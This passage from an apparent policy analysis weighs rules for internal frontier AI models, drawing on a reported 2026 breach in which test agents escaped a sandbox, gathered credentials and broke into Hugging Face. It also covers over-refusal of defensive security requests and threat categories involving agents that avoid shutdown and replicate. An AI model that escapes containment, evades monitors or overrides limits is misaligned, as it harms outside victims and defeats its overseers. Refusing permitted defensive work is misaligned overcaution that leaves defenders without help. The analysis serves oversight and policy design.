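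Developers could also make some tests safer without losing much information. Before the breach, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of the tasks may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the breach. Developers need hard tasks to find the limit of a model's ability, but they learn very little when an agent spends days on an impossible one. Shostack's *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* lists over-reliance on benchmarks first among its main lessons. A ban on internet access would lose more information, since Irregular, for one, considers access necessary for testing cyber ability fully.

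Tighter security slowed OpenAI's research. In July the company said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". In August it reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI gave no figure in either statement.

These costs are also a poor guide to what a rule would cost, because OpenAI was investigating a breach, patching flaws and rebuilding systems at the same time. Doing the security work before the breach might well have been cheaper.

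### Finding flaws before attackers do

Researchers with access to the strongest models can find weaknesses that attackers would otherwise find later. The best examples come from cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

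The cryptographer Matthew Green says there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world is moving to new algorithms that should withstand quantum computers, so experts can still reject a weak one before anyone depends on it.

The discoveries announced in December were more serious because they concerned cryptography that people already rely on. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

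According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography. The companies are still moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. They say they test models' code-breaking ability to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act.

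Two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, which suggests that others could too. But a head start helps only organisations that can use it, and many will take longer than Anthropic and OpenAI to replace their cryptography.

This kind of research is the clearest case for freedom to study a model. A model can look for a flaw in an algorithm without touching anyone's computer, so the work itself puts no outsider at risk, whereas OpenAI's agents were running commands on another company's servers. The results can still be dangerous if stolen, and VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports a fear among intelligence officials that China might steal them. It therefore seems that researchers can be free to study a model and still have a duty to guard both the model and its findings.

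*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) takes a similar view. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at MIT who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. Anthropic's recent conduct is consistent with this view. On 30 November, days before the joint statement, it published unrelated findings about lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum standards. Goldwasser judged that the attack described in those findings would need quantum resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use, so publishing it did little harm.

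### The reported pause in code-breaking research

The government may already have slowed this research without any rule. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The administration then asked them to pause.

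Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report that all three did. Its two anonymous sources said Google's cryptography research had stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. One source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

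The same sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, a right to see significant findings first, and limits on what commercial users could do. These measures might bar some foreign cryptographers from seeing their own results. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputes the accounts that a pause was requested.

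If those accounts are right, the pause is the best available evidence of how separate rules could hold back research. It stopped work that put no outside company at risk, at a time when defenders badly needed to know which algorithms were weak.

Not all developers see this as government interference. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies handle such research, and called code-breaking a "huge national security issue".

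Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the think tank ITIF, draws the opposite conclusion from history. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. If only people with the government's approval can look for flaws, the government's mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected. That is a strong reason to let independent researchers keep working, but it doesn't justify an AI company running attack agents on a badly isolated network.

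VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He thinks this is sensible but describes it as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". Opponents may therefore be comparing separate rules with a freedom that developers no longer have. Researchers could at least see what a published rule forbids and challenge it in court.

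### When safeguards block defenders

Hugging Face had the most publicised trouble with safeguards in 2026, when commercial models refused to help it analyse the July intrusion. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Its staff used the downloadable model GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

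Other defenders have had the same problem. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect computer networks. Models refused defensive requests that contained security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Refusals were most common for system hardening, or closing off weaknesses before an attack (43.8%), and for malware analysis (34.3%). The paper warns that refusals would hinder an autonomous defensive agent more than a person, because the agent cannot rephrase a refused request.

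Professionals interviewed by CyberScoop in July complained that safeguards got in the way, but these did not meaningfully prevent them from doing defensive work.

This evidence bears only indirectly on internal models, because it concerns safeguards that companies chose to put on public ones. It does suggest that a law should not require internal models to refuse the same requests from a developer's own security researchers. It is not an argument against isolating an internal model or reporting an accident, and Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

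OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider's real problem was having no way to check who was asking. The non-profit, which develops technology for such checks, suggests that a provider could make a narrow exception for a security team that proved the logs came from its own systems. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which offers vetted defenders more help. A developer can check its own staff more easily because it already knows who they are. A law could let named employees use a model without refusals and still require them to keep it away from other people's networks.

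### The line between research and use

Kwon and Casper want better oversight of internal models but accept that a poorly defined legal boundary could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. The boundary may be unclear because the same system can do the company's work while supplying data for its own improvement. If researchers cannot tell which activities the law covers, cautious ones may drop harmless projects or spend weeks consulting lawyers.

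Anthropic's new limits on cryptography show how restrictions can hinder research, although they are company policy for customers and not law. Grubbs (2026) reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that Anthropic now prohibits using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems it relies on. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters may also block the design of new cryptography and some work in number theory. A mathematician cannot always know in advance whether a result about prime numbers will help someone break a code.

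A research exemption can also be too generous. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies could use the EU's exemption for scientific research to avoid rules on commercial work, gaining the benefits of the research without sharing what they learned. Pistillo reads the EU's research exclusions as covering only some internal uses.

Uncertainty about what counts as research would matter less if duties depended on which systems a model could reach. Researchers could test a model on isolated machines without having to prove that their project was science, but the duties would apply to any project that connected the model to the internet. Some cases would still be doubtful, because agents can get out of machines that their developers believed were isolated.

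### University and small-company researchers

Rules modelled on the American state laws would probably have little direct effect on universities and small companies, because those laws put most duties on the largest developers. A rule based on a model's hacking ability could apply much more widely, including to a small security firm that tests a downloaded model. Such a firm would have fewer people to handle the paperwork than a large developer, though its mistakes could still hurt others.

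The indirect effects may be larger, because academics depend on models that companies build. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, has heard from colleagues that frontier models refused to help them with ordinary academic work, including some that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic's new filters apply even to customers in its Cyber Verification Program, so researchers who prove their identity can still be refused.

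Grubbs expects large companies such as Google to negotiate exceptions while startups and independent researchers get none. Some cryptographers might then leave for Europe, or join AI companies and work in secret. These are predictions from someone whose own work is at stake, but the complaint about unequal access is plausible.

Anthropic estimates that the filters will affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. But cryptographers account for very few of Anthropic's customers, so a filter could block a large share of their work and still affect only a tiny share of all sessions.

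No one appears to have measured how much research such restrictions have prevented or delayed at universities and small companies, or estimated how much separate rules for internal models would. Useful figures would include the number of abandoned projects, the length of delays and the number of researchers refused access. The only evidence so far is refusal rates, individual complaints and company statements.

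### Secrets and the incentive not to look

The December announcement shows one way to report a dangerous finding without giving the details to competitors or attackers. The government received the findings, and the public received a warning and advice to upgrade.

Confidentiality has limits, though. Grubbs recounts that by 7 December the New York Times had identified elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used family of methods, as an area of concern. Knowing the area is still far from having a working attack. A law could similarly let developers keep methods and model details confidential, but the fact that a model had broken into someone's systems is rarely a trade secret that deserves protection.

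A harder problem is that companies may learn less about their models if what they find brings new duties. Arnold and Llerena made this criticism of the state laws, and the reported pause gives it some support. If VandeHei is right, the companies told officials how much progress they were making, and officials then asked them to stop. A company that had not measured its progress, or had not reported it, could have carried on.

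Companies do sometimes look for problems anyway. Anthropic reviewed its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and published embarrassing results. But a law shouldn't rely on voluntary reviews. It could require a minimum set of tests, so that developers gain nothing by skipping them, and reserve penalties for hiding or ignoring a result. Regulators would also have to avoid treating every alarming result as a reason to stop the research that produced it.

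### Foreign and downloadable models

Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator who now runs an industry group for sharing threat information, told CyberScoop that limits on American models would not provide "five to ten years" of extra time. With open and foreign models only months behind, he doubted that the benefit justified the burden on law-abiding defenders. The security expert Christopher Soghoian makes a similar point about cryptography in the Reuters report, saying "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

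A two-month pause would use up two thirds of a 90-day lead, and the security weaknesses would still be there for someone else to find. This is a serious objection to rules meant to keep an adversary from gaining an ability.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the law can reach downloadable models, because most users get them from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which an American ban could cover. MacCarthy concedes that companies and computers outside American jurisdiction are a gap, and proposes cooperation with China, with access to the American market as leverage. Such cooperation might restrict ordinary companies' use of a dangerous model, but a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service would probably still get a copy.

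The objection is much weaker against rules meant to prevent accidents. Hugging Face needed OpenAI to contain its own agents, regardless of what any Chinese developer did. Such rules may slow American developers a little relative to foreign ones, but they protect people even if no other country copies them.

### Would liability be enough?

Some critics of regulation prefer to rely on liability, which is attractive for research because nobody has to define research or approve an experiment in advance. A team would owe damages if its agents broke into a company, but not if it broke a code on an isolated machine.

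However, liability cannot help victims who never notice a break-in or cannot trace it to a developer. It would therefore work better alongside a duty to report break-ins to victims, which would burden researchers very little.

Damages would also be a poor remedy for the theft of a model or a code-breaking method, because the losses could exceed what the developer could pay. The risk of damages could also discourage small laboratories more than clear safety rules would, since one large judgment might close a startup but not a company of OpenAI's size.

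## How do other fields regulate dangerous work inside the laboratory?

Laboratories that alter microbes, run small reactors or study deadly viruses can harm outsiders before they have a product to sell. Governments regulate these risks differently. The European Union scales its rules on genetic engineering to the risk of each activity. American law keeps regulation of research reactors to the minimum that safety allows, and the US government recently stopped funding some pathogen research altogether. The European rules are the closest comparison for internal AI models because separate laws cover contained work and release into the environment.

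### Genetic engineering in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) covers the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms. Contained use is any activity, from altering a microbe to storing or destroying it, in which a laboratory uses specific measures to limit the microbe's contact with people and the environment. The duties apply to the activity itself, whether or not anyone plans to sell the result.

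The laboratory first assesses the risk. It considers the harmful properties of the original microbe, the inserted genetic material and the altered microbe, then the scale and type of work. Based on this assessment, it assigns the work to one of four classes, which determines the permission and precautions the work needs.

| Class | Risk | Before work starts | Typical laboratory precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
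| 1 | None or negligible | One notice, when the premises are first used | Protective clothing, easily cleaned benches |
| 2 | Low | A notice for each use; a 45-day wait if the premises are new to class 2 work | Restricted access, treatment of waste to kill the microbes |
| 3 | Moderate | Written consent, with a decision due in 45 days, or 90 if the premises are new to the class | Separate laboratory, lower air pressure than outside, filtered exhaust air |
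| 4 | High | As for class 3 | Airlock, filters on air going in and out, showers, complete change of clothing |

A laboratory that is unsure which class applies must take the stricter precautions until it has enough evidence to justify weaker ones. It must tell the national authority as soon as possible about any change that could significantly affect the risk, and the authority can suspend or end the work. If a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside, there must be a published emergency plan before work begins. Laboratories must report accidents immediately, and national authorities carry out inspections. A laboratory can ask to keep some details confidential, but not its location, the class of work, the containment measures or the evaluation of foreseeable harm. In California, by contrast, developers' summaries of risk from internal AI use are kept secret.

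The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) regulates deliberate release, which it defines as intentionally introducing a modified organism into the environment without specific containment measures. Even a small field trial needs written consent, which the authority has 90 days to give or refuse. Selling the organism needs a further approval, which lasts at most ten years and which other member states can contest. Under the directive's "step by step" principle, developers loosen containment and increase the scale gradually, taking each step only if earlier results show that it is safe.

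This division fits the AI incidents of July 2026 fairly well. OpenAI's hacking tests would have been contained use, and the breach of Hugging Face an accident. AISI's tests, which deliberately gave models open internet access, would have looked more like a release and needed prior consent. Sending a microbe to another laboratory for contained work does not count as placing it on the market, much as sending a model to an outside tester does not count as deployment under California's SB 53. But the second laboratory has the same containment duties as the first, whereas SB 53 puts none on a testing firm that has never trained a frontier model.

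The European Commission's *experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2026) reports no accidents in the 27 member states, Iceland and Norway from 2022 to 2024. However, an unintended release counts as an accident only if it is "significant" and could be hazardous, and authorities mostly rely on biosafety officers to judge what is significant. Five countries reported lesser incidents, such as minor leaks and equipment failures. Inspectors also found laboratories that had started work without notifying anyone or had used rooms not approved for the containment level they needed.

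Canada asks its laboratories to report much more than Europe does. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, count 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022. Exposure was confirmed in 361 of them and ruled out in 355. The Canadian scheme also covers natural pathogens, so its totals are not comparable with Europe's. Still, a regulator that hears only about serious accidents will miss most of the warnings. The American state AI laws have this weakness, because most of their incident categories require death, injury or enormous damage.

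Licensing can delay research. *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe* (Sundaram, Ajioka and Molloy, 2023) describes the case of Colorifix, a company that dyes textiles with modified microbes. Its first licence in Portugal took more than eight months, but the second and third took about one month each. Ajioka co-founded the company, and the paper argues for more flexible rules. Some national authorities also told the Commission that understaffing had delayed their decisions.

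The industry lobby group EuropaBio makes a more basic objection in *Unlocking the potential of genetically modified microbial products in Europe* (2026): the rules depend on the process used to make an organism, which it thinks holds back innovation. The contained-use directive lets microbes be listed as exempt if they are proven safe enough, but Sundaram and colleagues found the list still empty 14 years after the directive was adopted. If lawmakers plan to exempt AI models later, once evidence shows they are harmless, those exemptions will probably be slow to come too.

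### American research reactors

Running a research reactor in the United States requires a licence. But section 104(c) of the Atomic Energy Act limits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to the "minimum amount of regulation" that will protect the public and national security while permitting "widespread and diverse research and development".

According to NRC's *The Application of Minimum Regulation to Research and Test Reactors* (2017), the agency bases its inspections on a reactor's power and, for security, on how much nuclear material it holds. Reactors below 2 megawatts got a shorter review when they renewed their licences. Research reactors have no resident inspectors, although power plants do. Kwon and Casper cite on-site NRC inspectors as an example of oversight that AI lacks, but that example fits power plants better than laboratories.

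Commercial reactors also need a review by an independent advisory committee and a mandatory hearing, and their licences run for at most 40 years. Under the NRC's *Cost Expenditure Criteria for Research and Development Utilization Facilities* (2026), a reactor useful for research can avoid these requirements if no more than 75% of its annual costs go to selling energy and other services, and no more than 50% to selling energy alone. Once licensed, operators can run many new experiments without asking the NRC if they stay within the limits of the approved safety case.

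Until recently, research reactors also had to renew their licences, usually every 20 years. That was hard for university reactors, some of which have a single part-time employee. It also gave the NRC poor information, because operators had to submit a full safety report only at renewal, and the agency found that some reports no longer properly described the reactor's approved safety case. The NRC's reform, published in the Federal Register (2024), abolished the expiry dates for research reactors from January 2025 and required updated safety reports at least every five years, which should give the regulator more current information. The NRC expects the reform to save the facilities $5.5 million over 20 years, and itself $12 million.

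It makes more sense to scale oversight of AI models to their power than to their purpose, so research use alone doesn't justify light rules for internal models. Research reactors get light rules largely because they are small. Many produce less than 2 megawatts of heat, against roughly 3,000 for a typical power reactor. In AI, the most powerful model is usually still in the laboratory while weaker ones are on sale. A test based on commercial income would also have classed OpenAI's prototype as research because it earned nothing, even though it did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

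### Dangerous pathogens

In July 2026 the US government adopted a policy banning federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. The National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement from the agency's director, describes this funding ban as the first explicit prohibition on such work.

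Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on what an experiment could lead to. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the policy prohibits seven outcomes, including making an agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one.

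Under new US rules on high-risk pathogen research, researchers must assess the risks and benefits of their projects before they apply for funding. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, an independent board then reviews any project that might fall under the ban, which funding agencies used to do themselves. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years. Privately funded research can go ahead without this review unless Congress passes a new law. Agencies had 120 days, until November, to publish detailed guidance.

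The policy is too new to show whether it has made research safer, but some drawbacks are already visible. Forty projects that officials paused in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter controls, who thinks the wording could make the policy anything from "too permissive to too restrictive".

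A funding ban also does little about ordinary mistakes in the laboratories that keep working. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, 69.3% of which involved procedural errors by staff.

This policy would be a poor model for AI. Frontier developers do not depend on federal grants, so the threat of losing them would have little effect. A ban on outcomes also assumes that researchers can predict what they will create. A virologist trying to make a virus more transmissible knows the experiment's purpose, but a model can become better at hacking as a by-product of learning to program.

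### Drug trials

Kwon and Casper also compare AI with medicine, and the comparison is a good argument for early disclosure. Drug companies must send the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, so the regulator is involved while the risks are least understood.

The comparison is weaker on timing. A drug company doesn't need the agency's clearance for early laboratory work, only before it first gives an experimental drug to people, which is a deliberate and easily recognised step. OpenAI never decided to expose Hugging Face to its prototype, so a rule triggered by a similar decision would have started too late.

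### What carries over to AI

Microbes and AI models can both multiply, and the European Union regulates the contained use of microbes partly because they can spread across borders. But a microbe has to leave a building physically, while a model's weights can leave through a network connection and run in another data centre the same day. Approving a building would therefore achieve little for AI. A regulator could instead approve a test environment, including its network connections, and require the developer to keep a record of every copy. Such a record might have helped OpenAI find every version of its prototype in July.

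Unknown abilities are a bigger problem. European laboratories classify their work starting from what is known about the parent microbe, but an AI developer often learns what a new model can do only by running the tests that might go wrong. The European rule for doubtful cases, which is to start with strict containment and relax it as evidence comes in, still works for AI models.

The newest models would always be doubtful cases, and a 90-day wait for each would be long when cyber abilities grow so quickly. Colorifix's experience suggests that the authority could reduce the delay by dealing quickly with later projects of the same kind after taking its time over a developer's first test facility. The authority would need staff who understand AI containment, and European authorities already struggle to find enough people for biology.

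Models also change far more often than reactors do. A safety report updated every five years would be useless for AI, since a model like Mythos Preview can improve markedly within weeks. The European duty to report significant changes as they happen would suit AI better. But it relies on laboratories to recognise which changes are significant, and inspectors have found laboratories that failed to report changes. An AI rule would therefore have to define which changes count as significant.

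The comparison is weakest on containment, because an AI model can look for faults in its sandbox and tamper with the tools that monitor it, which a microbe or a reactor can't do. A new model may also escape a sandbox that held last year's, whereas an air filter that stops one virus will generally stop another. OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox that the company had tested. A fixed list of precautions for AI, like the European table of airlocks and filters, would soon be out of date.

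The directive's general principles are less dated than its equipment list. They require laboratories to test their controls and, when necessary, to check for live organisms outside the main containment. An AI developer could likewise test its sandbox by having people attack it with help from a model as capable as the one under test, and could use systems that the tested model cannot reach to watch for escaped agents.

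The more routine duties, such as staff training, accurate records, inspections and immediate accident reports, are the easiest to apply to AI and are just as useful there. Procedural errors cause most laboratory accidents, and they also played a large part in the AI incidents, from Irregular's misconfigured network to OpenAI's decision to let its tests continue in June. An emergency plan might have required OpenAI's on-call staff to stop the run when the scanning alert came in, instead of leaving them to decide on the spot.

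Lawmakers would still have to decide what counts as contained. Sundaram and colleagues describe a test for arsenic in well water that used modified bacteria sealed inside a plastic case. It fitted neither European category, because the bacteria were contained but the test was meant for use outside a laboratory. They propose recognising degrees of "contained release". AI rules would need similar degrees, since many agents, including those in OpenAI's tests, have limited connections rather than full isolation or open internet access.

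## What should trigger extra controls?

A law that requires stronger containment or closer monitoring must specify when those duties begin. Lawmakers could use at least six criteria: the computing power used to train the model, the size of its developer, the model's measured cyber ability, the safeguards and permissions it runs with, how much the company uses it, and whether it has already caused an incident. For hacking tests, the safeguards and permissions are probably the most useful criterion, because the developer knows before the test starts whether refusals are off and what the model can reach. The other criteria are better for deciding which companies and models a regulator should watch.

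### Training compute

California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Outsiders can estimate which companies could reach it by looking at chip purchases and electricity use, and an inspector could check the exact figure against a company's computing logs.

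However, training compute is only a rough guide to ability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that almost certainly fell below the compute threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models of this type also do better when they have more time to think, which training compute does not measure. This omission is serious for hacking tests because testers deliberately give models large budgets.

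Developers could also exploit doubts about which computing counts toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing that generates artificial training data, or a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point. A company could also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then train a successor below it. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will cross a fixed threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have addressed this by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

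The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that any cyber threshold is hard to set, because abilities that are advanced today may become routine in defensive work. It suggests using compute as a first filter, then comparing each model that passes it with a reference model to see whether its general ability has changed materially. That seems about right, since a regulator can use compute to decide which models to ask about but not to determine which ones can hack.

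### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The state laws already use company size as a second test, but they measure it by revenue. Spending is the better measure for internal models, since a company that released nothing might have little revenue.

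The argument for this approach is partly practical. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models and are easier for legislators to track. Some risks also don't come from any single model. A thief might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge might work with a weaker model that has it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance, where American law often regulates the institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after shipping it. The Hugging Face breach fits the finance comparison because OpenAI's shared package store, its gaps in monitoring and its decision to restart the tests were all failings of the company. A rule for large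 developers would have covered both the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol.

An auditor could check a company's past spending from its accounts, but only the company knows what it plans to spend. A developer might try to stay under the limit by labelling research as something else or spreading costs across subsidiaries, so the law would have to count related companies together. A spending limit would still miss small testing firms such as Irregular. It also wouldn't identify when controls are needed, because a company that spends $1 billion runs many harmless jobs and its staff couldn't use the limit to work out which ones need a locked-down network.

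### Measured cyber ability

Developers' own cyber policies most commonly use thresholds based on a model's abilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Under most policies, developers assess whether a model would significantly help unskilled attackers and whether it could carry out a whole attack without human help. The table draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and, for Google DeepMind and Meta, the Forum's comparison from February 2026.

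| Company | Cyber threshold | Does it apply before internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws of practical use | Partly. Security controls apply during development, and safeguards against a misaligned model apply to large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model can develop zero-day attacks on many hardened critical systems unaided, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Yes, whatever the release plans |
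| Anthropic | None in its table of thresholds | No |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Apparently not. The review comes before external launch |
| Meta | The model can take over a well-protected corporate network by itself, or reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | The comparison does not say |

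At OpenAI's High level, the safeguards against a misaligned model depend on "large-scale" use, a gap that may have mattered in July. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was of similar size. But only a few employees used the prototype, so OpenAI could have argued that the safeguards did not yet apply.

The Critical level is stricter on paper, because the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that when the company could not rule out this level for Astra, it paused only the work that fell short of its new security controls. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra two days after confirming that the model had reached the level. None of this clearly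 broke the framework, because OpenAI was specifying the safeguards as it went along, but it shows how much freedom a company has in interpreting a threshold it wrote itself.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming.

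Hacking ability alone would not cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. The thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic does act on cyber risk anyway. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed a release to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay. But without a threshold, outsiders cannot predict when the company will act or hold it to a rule.

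Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments, but only for models that reach its thresholds for AI research. It published a new version of its framework in April 2026. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement overall but objects that it still depends on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

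None of these thresholds includes a test score. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help to an attacker or as security "best practice". An outside body such as AISI could check a company's rating, but only with access to the model. A developer could, deliberately or by accident, get a low rating by giving the model poor tools or too little time. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a legal trigger of this kind would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities.

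Some researchers have proposed a more demanding category, "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". These would conduct operations against well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or better. Besides hacking, they would have to run their own infrastructure, coordinate many copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid shutdown and improve themselves. OpenAI's framework lists similar abilities under "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", but treats them as a research topic and sets no threshold.

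The category is useful for deciding what to measure, since few hacking tests check whether an agent can pay for its own servers. But it would make a poor first trigger, because extra controls that began only at this level would have started too late for OpenAI's agents. Those agents coordinated through a message board, collected credentials and broke into Hugging Face, though nothing suggests that they could have supported themselves for months.

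### Safeguards and permissions

OpenAI's newest rules depend largely on what staff plan to do with a model. The monitoring it introduced after the breach begins when a sufficiently capable model uses tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends this monitoring to any use of Astra with tools. The company applies its strictest isolation to all cyber-related work and to any work involving Astra or specialised cyber models.

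A law could turn this approach into three yes-or-no questions: does the model lack the safeguards of a public version, can it run code, and can it reach a system outside the test? These criteria match the conditions behind the 2026 break-ins more closely than training compute or company size does. They would also apply to a contractor running the test.

An inspector could check the answers by reading configuration records and trying to reach the internet from a test machine. The definition of internet access should include a connection to any service that can itself reach the internet, because a developer could otherwise honestly describe a set-up like OpenAI's, with its shared package store, as offline. The questions should also cover whether safeguards are present, not whether someone removed them, because a model early in training may never have had any.

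Applying this trigger to everything could require a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. The trigger would also cover a student who removes the refusals from a weak model on a laptop, so a law would need to set a minimum level of model ability.

### Extent of internal use

State laws require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but they don't define the term. Anthropic's policy is a little more specific. Its risk reports must cover any internal model the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", as well as others that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses unreleased models and how the company reviews models before deploying them internally.

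Neither formulation includes a number, and counting staff would be misleading. If a handful of employees started 1,200 agents and ran them for one day, the agents would work 28,800 hours, the same as 720 people each working a 40-hour week. Agent-hours would be a better unit because they reflect how much a model could do before anyone notices a problem and how heavily the company relies on it, though they don't measure whether it can break into anything.

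If a threshold in agent-hours triggered the extra controls, the main evidence of use would be the company's own computing records. The company could stay below the threshold by dividing the work among several variants of one model, and Kwon and Casper expect such variants to multiply inside companies anyway. They also point out that a model may go from experiment to everyday reliance without a clear point of deployment. The threshold would at least create one, if the law counted all the variants together.

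### Past incidents

The state laws require companies to report a critical safety incident but don't require new restrictions after one. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach is a better example of an incident triggering extra controls. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could resume.

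A law could require something similar after any unauthorised access to an outside computer, however small the damage. Such a rule would be based on what a model and its developer had done, not on predictions. Victims' records could confirm many incidents, but some victims never notice a break-in.

Extra controls triggered by a break-in would come too late to protect the first victim. Developers could also avoid the trigger by not reviewing their logs, and a harsh penalty would discourage voluntary searches like the one in which Anthropic found break-ins by its own models. The controls would have to cover related models too, or a company could retire the model responsible and continue with a near-copy.

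### Six triggers and four cases

The table assumes that a large developer built the first three models. The fourth is a downloadable model that a university has retrained.

| Trigger | Internal prototype in a hacking test | Released model tested without safeguards | Half-trained snapshot | University's modified open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | Probably | Probably | Perhaps not yet | Depends on whether the original training counts |
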